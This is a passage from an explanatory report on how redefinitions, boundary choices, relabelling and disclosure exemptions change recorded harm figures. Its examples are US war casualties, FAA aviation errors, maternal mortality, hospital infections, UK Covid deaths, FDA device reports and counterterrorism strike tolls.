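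Whether 11 or 23 is the better figure depends on what the reader wants to know. The lower figure measures how deadly Iranian attacks were for American troops. The higher one is closer to the number who died because of the war, since it includes a refuelling crew that would not otherwise have been flying over Iraq that day. But 23 is probably too high, because some of the 12 might have died at home anyway, especially those who died of illness.

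Counting only hostile deaths lowers the toll far more in some military operations than in others. In Operation Iraqi Freedom, non-hostile deaths made up 937 of the 4,419 military deaths, or 21 per cent. In Operation Inherent Resolve, the campaign against the Islamic State group, they made up 95 of 118 by January 2025, or 81 per cent. A comparison between the two operations therefore needs to count the same categories of death in both.

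Non-hostile deaths are also easier to leave out of a war's toll altogether, because their connection to the fighting is less obvious than when a missile kills a soldier. If a soldier collapses at a base in a neighbouring country, someone has to decide which operation, if any, the soldier was serving. The disputes over the Iran toll later in the year were largely about such deaths.

### The major who was in another operation

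Major Sorffly Davius, a signals officer in the New York Army National Guard, died at a US camp in Kuwait on 6 March, a week into the war. The Pentagon said at the time that the death resulted from a "non-combat related incident". But it listed Davius under another operation, so the death did not count towards Epic Fury's total. Nick Turse, a reporter at The Intercept, spent more than six months asking why.

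Location alone could not determine whether a casualty should be counted under Inherent Resolve or the war with Iran. The Pentagon's list of places covered by Inherent Resolve includes Kuwait, Iraq and Jordan, which all also hosted troops involved in the war with Iran. The Pentagon initially said that two of the soldiers killed in Jordan in July were supporting the mission against the Islamic State. When two operations share a base, the record-keeper has to look at what each person was doing there.

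On 18 September the Washington Post reported that at least 22 service members had died, four more than the 18 in the public database. Shakil and Acharya (2026) summarised the report for Reuters in *US troop deaths in Iran war exceed Pentagon count*, noting that it relied on officials familiar with the Pentagon's internal figures. Hegseth called the Post's report "a complete lie". The Pentagon reported a nineteenth death on 21 September, so readers that week could easily have added the Post's four extra deaths to the new official count and taken the Post's total to be 23.

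On 9 October, the Pentagon corrected the count by adding Davius and a Navy suicide. This brought the total to 21, with 15 under Epic Fury and six under Overseas Operations, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US updates count of service members killed in Operation Epic Fury*. That was still one fewer than the Post had reported three weeks earlier. The Epic Fury toll therefore rose in October, long after the period covered by that heading had ended, because of a death in March. Two more non-hostile deaths raised the overall total to 23 later in the month, and it was still 23 when *Amid Iran conflict, ‘non-hostile’ deaths of 2 US airmen raise overseas toll* (Stassis, 2026) covered them in early November.

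Evidence from elsewhere in the military helped expose the omission. A National Guard news release described how the headquarters of Davius's division began combat operations when Epic Fury started, and its commander saluted Davius by name. In October, Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Finally Counts an Iran War Death*, described telling the Pentagon that its table wrongly showed no deaths from non-hostile illness or injury under Epic Fury. Three days later, the table showed one. The correction was possible because an outsider could compare the name, date and place of the death with other documents, but few safety databases provide those details.

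### Whose error was it?

In an older case from air traffic control, the label on a single event decided who looked unsafe. Controllers at the Dallas-Fort Worth radar facility guide aircraft to and from the area's airports. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) records a controller error if a controller's mistake lets two aircraft come closer together than the rules allow, and a pilot deviation if a pilot departs from an instruction. The aircraft may be just as close in both cases.

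The US transport department's inspector general found that, from about 2005 to 2007, managers at the facility had classified controllers' errors as pilots' errors or as non-events. Both labels made the facility's own performance look better. An error blamed on a pilot stays in the FAA's records, so a total that combines controllers' and pilots' errors doesn't change, but an error classified as a non-event drops out of that total.

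Suppose a facility records 20 controllers' errors and 30 pilots' errors in a year, and its managers relabel 12 of the controllers' errors, six as pilots' errors and six as non-events. The published figures become 8 and 36. Controllers' errors appear to have fallen by 60 per cent and pilots' errors to have risen by 20 per cent, while the combined total has fallen from 50 to 44. An outsider might notice that one figure fell as the other rose, but no published figure would rise to account for the six non-events.

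The mislabelling also leads the FAA towards the wrong remedy. If it believes that pilots are misunderstanding instructions, it may work on pilot training or clearer phrasing, but it has no reason to look at staffing or supervision in the radar room. The managers who chose the labels were also responsible for the facility's performance. The same conflict of interest can arise in any organisation that classifies its own failures.

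### When the definition itself becomes wider

Redefining a category can also change its count, without anyone moving a particular event. The FAA adopted the international definition of a runway incursion for fiscal year 2008, which began in October 2007, and its count of incursions rose sharply.

The FAA previously counted an event as a runway incursion only if it created a collision risk or a loss of required separation with an aircraft that was taking off or landing, or about to do so. The international definition, set by ICAO, covers any incorrect presence of an aircraft, vehicle or person on the protected area of a runway. If a maintenance truck crosses a runway without permission while no aircraft is near, that is an incursion under the ICAO definition, but the FAA had put such events in a separate category, "surface incidents".

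The new definition makes American figures easier to compare with those of other countries and brings more near misses and hazards into the main count. But it also creates a break in the series, as the military's higher cutoffs did, though this one makes safety seem to get worse rather than better.

An invented example shows how to separate the effect of a new definition from a change in the number of events. Suppose a country records 30 runway incursions and 50 surface incidents in one year, and 40 of those surface incidents would count as incursions under a new, wider definition. The following year it adopts that definition and reports 77 incursions. The published count has risen by 157 per cent. But the first year's total would have been 70 under the wider definition, so the like-for-like increase is only 10 per cent. The new definition accounts for 40 of the 47 additional incursions, though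 the other seven may deserve attention.

The FAA also grades incursions by severity, from A for the most serious to D for those with no immediate safety consequences. A truck on an empty runway belongs in D. A new definition that adds such events should raise the number of minor incursions but barely change the number of serious ones. If serious incursions rose as steeply as the total, the new definition could not fully explain the increase.

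### What an outsider can check

These cases show three ways of moving events between categories: relabelling single events, splitting a category by date or place, and redefining the category. Some leave more evidence than others, so an outsider can do more about those.

A split by date or place is the easiest to undo if the record-keeper publishes all the parts, because an outsider can add them up and compare the sum with the old total. In the Iran case this takes a minute for deaths, but a reader whose news report quotes only the first heading may not know that the second exists. It also helps to look for a written boundary, including a rule for events that straddle it, and to compare the boundary's date with the date it was announced. The Pentagon applied a 7 July boundary to deaths it had already counted under the older heading. If it had announced the boundary in advance, it could not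 have chosen the date after seeing the casualties.

Dated copies of the record also help here, because online totals can change without showing the earlier figure. The senators' letter gives the database's death toll as 14 on 21 July, and a footnote gives it as 18 on 23 July. Toropin and ABC News report almost the reverse, a fall from 18 to 14. Cached pages or different tables within the database might explain the conflict, but nobody outside the Pentagon can easily tell without saved copies.

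Adding up the published categories may not be enough after a redefinition. If the newly included events were already counted in a neighbouring category, as surface incidents were, an outsider can at least see whether that category shrank as the other grew. Otherwise the old totals contain no information about them. The most useful evidence is dual coding, in which the record-keeper classifies the same events under both definitions for at least one year. An outsider can ask for the dual-coded records and can look for a severe subclass that the change should not affect. The wording of the two definitions also indicates which events should enter or leave, and the detailed records should match.

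Events that are relabelled one at a time are the hardest to detect, because the categories, definitions and boundaries all look the same. A fall in one category alongside a rise in its neighbour is a warning sign, but real changes can produce the same pattern. A stronger test is to have someone independent reclassify a sample of events from the original evidence, without seeing the first label. Outsiders can do this only if they have descriptions of individual events, including those in discarded reports, because reports judged not to be events appear in no category. The same difficulty arises when a hospital recodes a death or a company changes the automation level it assigns to a vehicle.

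## How have changes in medical definitions altered recorded harm?

Death certificates and laboratory results often remain available after definitions change, so researchers can recount the same cases under another definition and see how much the total differs. They have done this for deaths linked to pregnancy in the United States, urinary infections in American hospitals and Covid-19 deaths in England, so the effect of a definition is easier to measure in these areas than in military aviation.

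### A checkbox on the death certificate

The World Health Organization counts a death as maternal if a woman dies during pregnancy or within 42 days of its end, from any cause that the pregnancy or its management brought on or made worse. Accidents and unrelated illnesses don't count. US statisticians work from death certificates, and doctors often left pregnancy off them. If a doctor wrote only "stroke", the statisticians couldn't tell that the woman had given birth a week earlier.

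To find maternal deaths that records had missed, a new standard death certificate in 2003 added checkboxes asking whether a woman was pregnant when she died, or had been in the previous 42 days or the previous year. Four states used the checkboxes in 2003 and every state did by 2017, according to Our World in Data's *The rise in reported maternal mortality rates in the US* (2024). If a woman aged 10 to 54 died of a medical condition, a tick for pregnancy at death or in the previous 42 days was enough for the coding system to class the death as maternal. This changed the evidence needed to count a death as maternal without changing the written definition.

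When a state adopted the checkbox, its reported maternal death rate typically jumped from about 10 to about 20 per 100,000 live births and then levelled off. Because states adopted it in different years, the national rate rose gradually and looked like a worsening trend. If states with a tenth of the country's births had adopted it each year, the national rate would have climbed from 10 to 20 over a decade without any change in women's care.

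In *The Impact of the Pregnancy Checkbox and Misclassification on Maternal Mortality Trends*, Rossen, Womack and colleagues (2020) compared maternal mortality rates just before and just after each US state added a pregnancy checkbox to its death certificates. They worked at the statistics centre of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which publishes the official rate. They estimated that the checkbox raised the recorded rate by an average of 9.6 deaths per 100,000 births. After adjusting for this, they found no significant change in the rate between 1999 and 2017.

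In *Evaluation of the pregnancy status checkbox on the identification of maternal deaths*, Hoyert, Uddin and Miniño (2020) used a form of dual coding, recoding the maternal deaths of 2015 and 2016 without the checkbox. The original count was about three times as high as the recoded one, and more than 14 times as high among women aged 40 and over.

Some of the additional deaths were maternal deaths that the old certificates would have missed, but others were mistakes. In 2013, certificates recorded 147 women aged 85 or over as pregnant at death or within the previous year. A review of Texas cases cited by Rossen and colleagues found no evidence of pregnancy within 42 days of death in about half of the supposed maternal deaths.

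The CDC had stopped publishing an official national rate after the 2007 figure because the states' records were no longer comparable. It resumed with the figure for 2018, when it also began to disregard the checkbox for women aged 45 or older. The official rate then nearly doubled, from 17.4 in 2018 to 32.9 in 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Maternal Mortality Trends in the United States* (2026).

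### The recount and its critics

Joseph, Lisonkova and colleagues re-examined all US deaths from 1999 to 2021 in *Maternal mortality in the United States* (2024). They counted a death as maternal only if the certificate mentioned pregnancy among the causes of death; a ticked pregnancy checkbox was not enough. NYU Langone, a co-author's hospital, gives the official rates for comparison, and HealthDay's *Maternal Deaths Overestimated With Reliance on Pregnancy Checkbox* reports the results of the recount. The corrected rates in the last row come from a later analysis by the same team.

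| Deaths per 100,000 live births | 1999–2002 | 2018–2021 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official method | 9.7 | 23.6 | +144% |
| Recount: pregnancy named as a cause | 10.2 | 10.4 | +2% |
| Recount: direct obstetric causes only | 7.05 | 5.82 | −17% |
| Recount, corrected for missed and false cases | 16.7 | 16.1 | −4% |

Direct obstetric causes are complications of the pregnancy itself, such as severe bleeding. Indirect causes are other illnesses that pregnancy makes worse. A ticked pregnancy checkbox can easily mislead about indirect causes, because a woman may have been pregnant and ill without one affecting the other. In 2018–2021 the checkbox accounted for 87 per cent of the indirect deaths in the official count but only 38 per cent of the direct ones. Joseph and colleagues also found that maternal deaths among women with cancer had risen 46-fold. Pregnancy is very unlikely to have become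 46 times more dangerous for cancer patients in 20 years, so most of those deaths were probably incidental to the pregnancy.

The CDC rejected the study's conclusion. It told NPR, in a report carried by Michigan Public (2024), that methods like this one "are known to produce a substantial undercount". It gave ProPublica the example of a pregnant woman who dies of hypertension. If the doctor writes "hypertension" and leaves out the pregnancy, the checkbox should still flag the death, but the recount would leave it out. Joseph agreed that the method probably gives too low a rate, but defended it as the best available way to tell whether the rate had risen.

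Both sides can be right, because a method that misses the same share of deaths every year still gives the correct trend. The dispute therefore depends on whether that share stayed the same. In response to critics, Joseph and colleagues estimated how many maternal deaths the recount had missed and how many other deaths it had wrongly included. Zeitlin's editorial on the dispute, *Perinatal Epidemiology When Data Are Imperfect* (2025), reports the corrected rates as 16.7 in the first period and 16.1 in the second. The recount's rate was about 61 per cent of the corrected rate in the first period and about 65 per cent in the second.

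Those percentages depend on assumptions. Doctors who have a box to tick might stop mentioning pregnancy elsewhere on the certificate. If the recount had found 60 per cent of maternal deaths in the first period but only 45 per cent in the second, the actual figure would have risen from 17 to 23 even though the recount showed a flat trend.

*Trends in Maternal, Fetal, and Infant Mortality in the US, 2000-2023* (Park, Bilinski and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by comparing states that had adopted the checkbox with states that had not yet adopted it. It estimated that the checkbox raised the reported rate by 6.78 deaths per 100,000 births, or 66 per cent of the increase between 2000 and 2019. But the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 14 to 117 per cent, so the checkbox could account for a small part of the rise or for all of it. Earlier studies, which used different states and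 years, had put its share at between 31 and 90 per cent. On this evidence, the checkbox probably caused most of the increase before the pandemic, though a modest real rise remains possible.

A change of definition is a poor explanation for the jump in maternal mortality in 2021, because the CDC had been using the same coding method since 2018. Park and colleagues also calculated a rate without the vaguely described causes of death that the checkbox had inflated most. This rate stayed between 6.75 and 10.24 from 2000 to 2020, reached 18.86 in 2021 and fell back to 10.23 in 2022. The official rate also peaked in 2021. Robert Anderson, the CDC's head of mortality statistics, conceded that the agency's figures had gone "from underestimating to overestimating" but was fairly confident that the increases since 2018 were real, according to the Washington Examiner's *Maternal mortality crisis may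 be greatly overstated by measurement change, study finds*. The four-year average in the recount would hide much of a one-year peak.

The official US maternal mortality rate fell from 22.3 deaths per 100,000 live births in 2022 to 18.6 in 2023 and 17.9 in 2024. During those years the CDC began asking states to check the pregnancy box on death certificates against doctors' accounts and other records. CDC's *Maternal Mortality Data* reports that about 26 per cent of the records that states verified in 2024 contained checkbox errors. Many of these errors concerned women aged 45 or older, for whom the 2018 rule already disregards the checkbox, but a substantial number concerned younger women. Better checking may therefore explain part of the fall, along with the end of the pandemic's worst phase.

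Zeitlin found published US maternal mortality rates ranging from 8 to 30, depending on the definition and data source. She recommends that researchers show this uncertainty instead of giving a single rate. *Pregnancy- and Abortion-Related Mortality in the US, 2018-2021*, published in January 2026, does so by calculating a range under different assumptions about misclassified pregnancies. Zeitlin also quotes a commentator who points out that, under every definition, Black and Native American mothers die at at least three times the rate of the comparison group.

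### Infections that no longer qualified

Bacteria can enter the bladder along a urinary catheter, a tube that drains urine. American hospitals report the resulting infections to a CDC surveillance network, and federal payment programmes reward or penalise hospitals partly on their infection rates. The rate is usually the number of infections per catheter-day, which is one patient with a catheter for one day.

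In January 2015 the CDC narrowed its definition of catheter-associated urinary tract infection (CAUTI). It stopped counting yeast and other non-bacterial organisms, and raised the minimum bacterial growth in a urine sample to 100,000 colony-forming units per millilitre. Excluding yeast made medical sense because it often lives in a patient's urine without causing symptoms. *Impact of Modified CDC/NHSN Surveillance Definition on the Incidence of CAUTI* (Mahapatra, Behera and colleagues, 2019) cites national data from 2013 in which *Candida* yeasts made up 26.1 per cent of the organisms behind these infections. A typical hospital could therefore have expected its recorded infections to fall by roughly a quarter from the exclusion of yeast alone, and further because of the higher bacterial minimum.

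*Catheter-associated urinary tract infections (CAUTIs) and non-CAUTI hospital-onset urinary tract infections* attributes most of the fall in recorded rates to the 2015 change and an earlier one in 2009, which had excluded patients with bacteria in their urine but no symptoms. Its main evidence is that the rate of positive urine cultures seems not to have changed, although fewer of the results met the definition. This is good evidence that the rule mattered, but it doesn't rule out better care, because positive cultures include harmless bacteria as well as infections. The paper also attributes some of the decline to prevention guidelines.

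Researchers needed to apply the same definition to every year to tell whether care had improved. *Association Between Federal Value-Based Incentive Programs and Health Care–Associated Infection Rates* examined whether payment incentives had reduced infections. It applied the stricter rule throughout, counting only infections with at least 100,000 colony-forming units of bacteria. This approach works when a definition becomes narrower, because the old records already contain every case that would still qualify. It would not have worked for the pregnancy checkbox, which in effect broadened the definition of a maternal death.

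In January 2015, the same month the definition changed, reporting also became compulsory for additional hospital units. Including these units would have added infections to the record while the new definition removed others, making the net change hard to interpret. The researchers therefore used only adult critical care units that had been required to report since 2012.

*Dropping the urine culture*, a 2025 study of a new ordering panel for suspected urinary infections, recalculated one hospital's 2014 infections under the 2015 definition, then compared the trend before and after the panel was introduced. It also calculated infections per patient-day, because the rate per catheter-day can rise even when infections fall. For example, a hospital with 10 infections in 5,000 catheter-days has a rate of 2 per 1,000. If staff then remove catheters from the patients who need them least, preventing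 2 infections and cutting 2,000 catheter-days, the hospital has 8 infections in 3,000 catheter-days, and its rate rises to 2.7 per 1,000.

Recalculating old cases cannot correct for a change in testing. A hospital that orders fewer urine cultures will record fewer infections, whether or not its patients are healthier. Ordering fewer cultures may be good medicine if the skipped tests would mostly have found harmless bacteria, but the infection rate alone doesn't show whether they would have.

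Some infections may also have moved to another category. Hospitals separately report bloodstream infections in patients who have a central line, a tube into a large vein. They can leave out infections that began elsewhere, such as in the bladder. Once yeast in the urine stopped counting as a urinary infection, hospitals could no longer attribute yeast in the blood to it, so they might have to report the case as a central line infection. The paper that credits the definition changes cites research showing that a new urinary definition can increase reported bloodstream cases in this way.

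### Twenty-eight days after a positive test

Early in the pandemic, Public Health England (PHE), then the country's public health agency, counted as a Covid-19 death anyone who had ever tested positive and later died of any cause. It had chosen this rule in April 2020 to avoid underestimating the toll. The rule set no time limit between test and death, so someone who had a mild infection in March and died of cancer in July counted as a Covid death. The number of survivors who might die of something else grew every week.

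From 12 August 2020, the daily COVID-19 death figures for all four UK nations counted only deaths within 28 days of a positive test, a limit Scotland already used. Pulse Today reported that the UK total fell by 5,377 in a day, to 41,329. All the deaths removed were in England. Heneghan and Oke (2020), in *Public Health England has changed its definition of deaths*, calculated that England's total fell by 13 per cent, from 42,072 to 36,695. The proportional drop was much larger in the most recent months. England's recorded deaths for July fell from 2,086 to 574, because few people were then dying soon after a positive test but many had tested positive in the spring.

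The 28-day limit also removed real Covid deaths. UKHSA's *Behind the headlines* (2020), PHE's account of the change, describes a review of 41,598 deaths reported by 3 August. Of these, 4,219 fell outside the limit, and doctors had put Covid on the death certificate in 2,295 of them. Judged by the certificates, the limit removed 2,295 true cases along with 1,924 false ones. The account doesn't explain why the review excluded 4,219 deaths when the published total fell by 5,377. Some false cases also stayed in the count, since people can die of something else within 28 days of a positive test.

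Public Health England's original total was lower than the number of death certificates that mentioned Covid, partly because many people had died without a test. The 28-day limit reduced the cumulative total, moving it further from the certificate count, but made the figures for that summer's deaths much more accurate.

| Measure | What it misses | What it wrongly includes | England's total, August 2020 |
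|---|---|---|---|
| Death at any time after a positive test | People who never had a positive test | Later deaths from other causes | 42,072 |
| Death within 28 days of a positive test | The same people, and those who died more slowly | Other causes within 28 days | 36,695 |
| Death within 60 days, or later with Covid on the certificate | People who never had a positive test, and late deaths without Covid on the certificate | Other causes within 60 days | About 40,400 |
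| Covid on the death certificate | Cases the doctor did not recognise | Cases the doctor wrongly suspected | Above 42,072 |

PHE's compromise, the 60-day measure, covered 96 per cent of the deaths in the review, against 88 per cent for the 28-day limit, but PHE planned to publish it only once a week. Death certificates involve a doctor's judgement and don't require a test, but they took longer to reach the statisticians. PHE acknowledged that no agreed number of days separates a Covid death from an unrelated one. Academics at the Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine had called for a 21-day limit, according to the UK government's *New UK-wide methodology agreed to record COVID-19 deaths*.

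Counting excess deaths avoids the problem of deciding what killed each person, because it compares all deaths with the average for the same weeks in earlier years. The Office for National Statistics counted 57,592 more deaths than the five-year average in England and Wales between late March and 7 August 2020. That figure includes people who died because the pandemic disrupted their care, and any fall in other kinds of death reduces it. Starting the count at the beginning of the year lowers the total to 52,737, because deaths before late March had been below average.

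PHE handled the change better than the Pentagon handled its Iran casualties. On the day the new rule took effect, PHE published the reason for it and the size of the reduction, so readers who disagreed with the 28-day limit could still see its effect on the total. It also provided a second measure for the longer-term toll.

### Missed cases and false cases

A broad definition catches more true cases but also more false ones. Suppose 100,000 people die in a year, 1,000 of them from a particular disease. A narrow definition counts a death only if a doctor names the disease as a cause. A broad one counts any death with a ticked box or positive test for the disease, and a middle one also requires some sign of the disease in the medical notes.

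| Definition | True cases found | True cases missed | False cases included | Recorded total | Recorded total if true cases fall by a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 600 | 400 | 20 | 620 | 500 |
| Middle | 800 | 200 | 200 | 1,000 | 840 |
| Broad | 950 | 50 | 990 | 1,940 | 1,750 |

The broad definition wrongly includes only 1 per cent of the 99,000 unrelated deaths, but because the disease is rare, these false cases outnumber the true ones. Similarly, far more women die of other causes than of pregnancy, so a few careless ticks on American death certificates had a large effect.

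False cases also make changes in true cases look smaller. When true cases fall by a fifth, the narrow total falls by 19 per cent but the broad total falls by only 10 per cent, because it includes more false cases, which remain. Switching definitions can even reverse the trend. If the record-keeper moves from the narrow definition to the broad one in the year that true cases fall, the recorded total nearly triples, from 620 to 1,750.

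The middle definition gives the right total in the first year only because its 200 missed cases and 200 false ones cancel out. That is good enough for a reader who wants to know how many people died, but an investigator trying to learn from individual deaths would be studying the 200 false cases without seeing the 200 missed ones.

Rossen and colleagues use a formula that corrects a total for both errors:

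True total = recorded total × p ÷ s

Here p is the share of recorded cases that are true, and s is the share of true cases that the record includes. For the broad definition, p is 950 ÷ 1,940, or about 0.49, and s is 0.95, so the formula gives 1,000 true cases from the 1,940 recorded. Finding p requires checking a sample of the recorded cases. Finding s is harder because it requires searching for true cases among the deaths that the record left out. A change of definition may alter either share, so both need measuring again afterwards.

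The choice between a broad and a narrow definition depends on whether missing true cases or counting false ones does more damage. PHE had good reason to prefer a broad rule in April 2020, when underestimating a new epidemic could have been disastrous, and a narrower one in August, when it needed to see whether deaths were still falling. A record-keeper with enough staff can reduce both errors by starting with a broad definition and checking each case, as the CDC now does when the pregnancy box is ticked on a death certificate. If reviewers removed nine-tenths of the false cases from the broad count above, they would be left with 950 true cases and 99 false ones. Outsiders can repeat such a check only if they can see the individual records, and disclosure exemptions kept them from seeing those for some medical device reports.

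## What do exemptions from disclosure leave out of public totals?

A disclosure exemption lets an organisation leave an event unreported, or report it without adding it to the public record. Public totals omit events withheld this way, even when they are severe and easy to categorise.

Some exemptions remove the duty to report, as with the small American employers who don't have to record injuries. The authorities and the public may therefore never learn of an event. Other exemptions let an organisation combine many events in one summary, which can preserve the number of events but loses most of the detail. A regulator may also receive full reports and withhold them from the public. California's law on the most capable AI models exempts incident reports from public-records requests, and the US road safety regulator lets companies redact the narratives in their crash reports.

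Suppose a manufacturer's device malfunctions 1,000 times in a year, and an exemption covers 900 of those malfunctions.

| Rule for the 900 malfunctions | Malfunctions the regulator knows of | Reports the public can count |
|---|---|---|
| No exemption | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| No report required | 100 | 100 |
| Four quarterly summaries, published | 1,000 | 104 |
| Full reports, kept from the public | 1,000 | 100 |

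The three exemptions produce almost the same public count, so a reader can't tell from the count which one applied. But the chances of recovering the true number differ greatly. If the summaries state how many malfunctions they cover, a careful reader can add up those figures and get 1,000. If the regulator has the full reports, it can release them later. If the manufacturer never had to report, there may be no record to release.

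### Surgical staplers and the hidden database

Manufacturers must tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when their medical devices malfunction or may have caused a death or serious injury. The agency publishes these reports in a database called MAUDE, which doctors and researchers search for signs of a dangerous product. But from 1997 to June 2019, according to the FDA's *MDR Data Files*, the agency also ran a programme called Alternative Summary Reporting. Manufacturers with an exemption could report certain "well-known and well-characterized events" in a spreadsheet that did not go into MAUDE.

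The programme began as a way to save time. Larry Kessler, a former FDA official, recalled that about 15 staff had to review thousands of reports a month, many of them nearly identical. Receiving a spreadsheet every quarter, half-year or year instead let reviewers look for new problems and sudden increases. The exemptions covered serious injuries as well as malfunctions. Deaths still had to go into MAUDE, except for some sudden deaths among people with certain heart valves.

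*Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*, published by Kaiser Health News (now KFF Health News) in March 2019, revealed that manufacturers had sent at least 1.1 million reports to the hidden database since 2016. The FDA's yearly figures support this. Manufacturers filed about 481,000 reports in 2017 and, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, at least 235,000 in the first nine months of 2018. If they filed 431,000 in 2016, as they did in 2014, the total is about 1.15 million. MAUDE's files contain about 939,000 device records for 2017, so the hidden reports made up roughly a third of the combined total that year.

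For some devices the share was far higher. A surgical stapler cuts and seals tissue, and if it fails to seal a major blood vessel, the patient can bleed to death within minutes. In 2016 MAUDE received 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions, while the hidden database received nearly 10,000 malfunction reports, so less than 1 per cent of the total was public. After a stapler locked up during an operation, the surgeon Douglas Kwazneski searched MAUDE and found nothing. Kwazneski then surveyed leading surgeons, and more than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had.

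Medtronic, which owns the stapler maker Covidien, used reporting exemptions until July 2017. Its public reports of problems with staples rose from 1,000 in 2015 to 11,000 in 2018. The increase is close to the number of stapler reports hidden in 2016, so the end of the exemptions is a much more likely explanation than staples becoming more dangerous. But the new reports were filed under "staples", and there were only 79 public reports under "staplers" in 2018, so a surgeon who searched for "staplers" would still have missed the new reports.

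The exemption also distorted comparisons between brands. Ethicon, the other major stapler maker, said it had not used an exemption, so its malfunctions would have appeared in MAUDE while many of Medtronic's did not. Christine Posin, a consultant to device companies, pointed out that sales representatives could print the public reports and ignore the rest. Reported deaths were a better indication of the danger. Medtronic had publicly reported more than 250 deaths involving staplers or staples since 2001, which is hard to reconcile with a device that seemed to misfire only a few dozen times a year.

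KFF Health News found other exemptions that let one report cover many injuries or deaths. Makers of pelvic mesh, an implant that supports a woman's pelvic organs, could file one public "injury" report for a batch of lawsuits. The spreadsheet behind one such report listed 1,175 injuries. Makers of heart devices could summarise deaths recorded in medical registries, and a single filing covered as many as 347. These companies had a reasonable argument that separate reports might count the same patient twice, since a hospital or doctor might also report the death. That risk justifies removing duplicates, but it doesn't justify making 347 deaths look like one report.

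### What the FDA did next

The FDA had already revoked most of the exemptions in 2017. It required the manufacturers that kept theirs to file a public "companion report" giving the number of events in each quarterly spreadsheet. This helps explain why the agency could say that nearly all the data since 2017 were public even though reporters still couldn't see the individual cases.

The FDA ended its exemption programme in June 2019. Shuren, the head of its device centre, said in *Statement on agency's efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting* that the agency had granted 108 exemptions since 1997 and was revoking the last 13, which covered dental implants, implantable defibrillators and pacemaker electrodes. The agency also posted the old spreadsheets online. KFF Health News counted 5.7 million incidents in them, whereas the FDA describes more than six million records.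 Follow-up reports on the same event may account for some of the difference.

The FDA says it had not published the reports because their format was incompatible with MAUDE. That explains why they weren't in MAUDE, but the FDA could have posted the spreadsheets separately years before it did. Researchers can now combine them with MAUDE data into a like-for-like series if they remove follow-up reports and don't also count companion reports.

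Summary reporting still exists in a more open form. FDA's *Voluntary Malfunction Summary Reporting Program* describes a programme, begun in 2018, that lets manufacturers of eligible devices report malfunctions in quarterly summaries. Each summary must cover a single combination of brand, model and problem and state how many malfunctions it includes. The summaries are public, and deaths and serious injuries still require individual reports. The law still allows manufacturers to request other exemptions. The FDA launched a new database in March 2026 and planned to move device reports into it by the end of May, but law firm Morgan Lewis' note *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) explains that the launch did not change what manufacturers must report.

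Counting reports can therefore still understate or overstate the number of events. One summary report may cover hundreds of malfunctions, and a single event can produce four records if a hospital, a distributor, the manufacturer and a volunteer all report it.

### Civilian deaths outside "areas of active hostilities"

The US government's count of people killed in counterterrorism strikes is harder to check because the government has published only totals. ODNI's *Summary of Information Regarding U.S. Counterterrorism Strikes Outside Areas of Active Hostilities* (2016), from the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, covers 473 strikes from January 2009 to the end of 2015. It estimates that the strikes killed between 2,372 and 2,581 combatants and between 64 and 116 non-combatants.

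Independent estimates of civilian deaths were much higher, and ODNI acknowledged that they ranged from more than 200 to slightly more than 900. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Obama drone casualty numbers a fraction of those recorded by the Bureau* (2016) gives 380 to 801, based on news reports, leaked documents, court papers and its own fieldwork. Zenko (2016), in *Questioning Obama's Drone Deaths Data*, averaged several monitoring groups' figures and got 474, though that includes strikes under President George W. Bush.

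The Bureau found the minimum totals for everyone killed "strikingly similar", at 2,436 in the official figures and 2,753 in its own. This suggests that the two sides mostly counted the same deaths but disagreed about who was a civilian. However, the Bureau's minimum was 317 higher for all deaths and 316 higher for civilians, so in principle the government could have left out the disputed civilians rather than misclassified them. The totals alone don't show which error was more common.

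ODNI's explanation relied partly on how it classified people. It excluded from the non-combatants anyone who belonged to a hostile armed group, took a direct part in hostilities or was "targetable in the exercise of U.S. national self-defense". This last criterion makes the count depend on the government's own view of whom it could lawfully attack. ODNI denied that it treated every man of military age as a combatant, and said its upper figure could include people whose status was unclear. It also said secret intelligence could identify fighters whom outside groups had mistaken for civilians. That may well be true, but outsiders could not check it because the summary gave no dates, places or names.

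The geographic limit excluded far more strikes than its wording suggested. For 2016, ODNI's *Summary of 2016 Information Regarding United States Counterterrorism Strikes* (2017) reports 53 strikes and one civilian death. It excludes areas of active hostilities and names Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria as such areas. But Savage (2017), in *U.S. counterterrorism airstrikes away from combat zones killed just one civilian*, noted that the government had also given this label to the area around Sirte, in Libya. U.S. Africa Command's *U.S. airstrikes in support of GNA* (2016) reports 495 American air strikes there between August and early December, which the total of 53 can't include.

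ODNI also said it had found "no discrepancies" with credible outside reports for 2016. Yet Purkiss (2017), writing for the Bureau, counted four to six civilian deaths in Yemen, Somalia and Pakistan that year. One was Mohammed Azam, a taxi driver who, according to his family, died while driving a Taliban leader without knowing who his passenger was. The government could find no discrepancy only if it counted such deaths differently or decided that the reports weren't credible.

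An executive order required a new summary every year, but the Trump administration did not publish one for 2017. It said civilian casualties had not increased. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *US mulls more secrecy on drones* (2018) explains why that claim was hard to assess. The administration had reportedly declared parts of Yemen and Somalia areas of active hostilities, so strikes there might no longer have counted. The worst case in the Bureau's 2017 records, in which it found that 25 civilians had died in the Yemeni village of Yakla, would not have counted either way because it was a ground raid.

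President Trump revoked the reporting duty on 6 March 2019. The Federal Register's *Revocation of Reporting Requirement* (2019) cites a separate law under which the Pentagon reports civilian casualties each year, and the administration called the old summary "superfluous". But Just Security, a law and policy journal, pointed out that the Pentagon's reports don't cover strikes by the CIA, the number of strikes or the number of combatants killed. Congress later required a report to lawmakers on strikes outside areas of active hostilities, initially until 2022. Crow (2023), in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 118–10*, proposed extending this requirement to 2027 and publishing the unclassified version of the report.

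The Pentagon's reports are more detailed than the old summaries. The Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026) attributes 153 civilian deaths in 2025 to three air strikes in Yemen and gives the date, place and toll of each. The 2024 count was two, according to Al-Monitor (2026). The 2025 count could still rise, because the military was assessing another 15 incidents in Yemen. The 2025 count includes no civilian deaths from strikes on people whom the department calls "narco-terrorists" in the Western Hemisphere. The report refers readers to the legal definitions of "civilian" and "combatant" on this point, so that zero count depends on how the department classified the people it killed.

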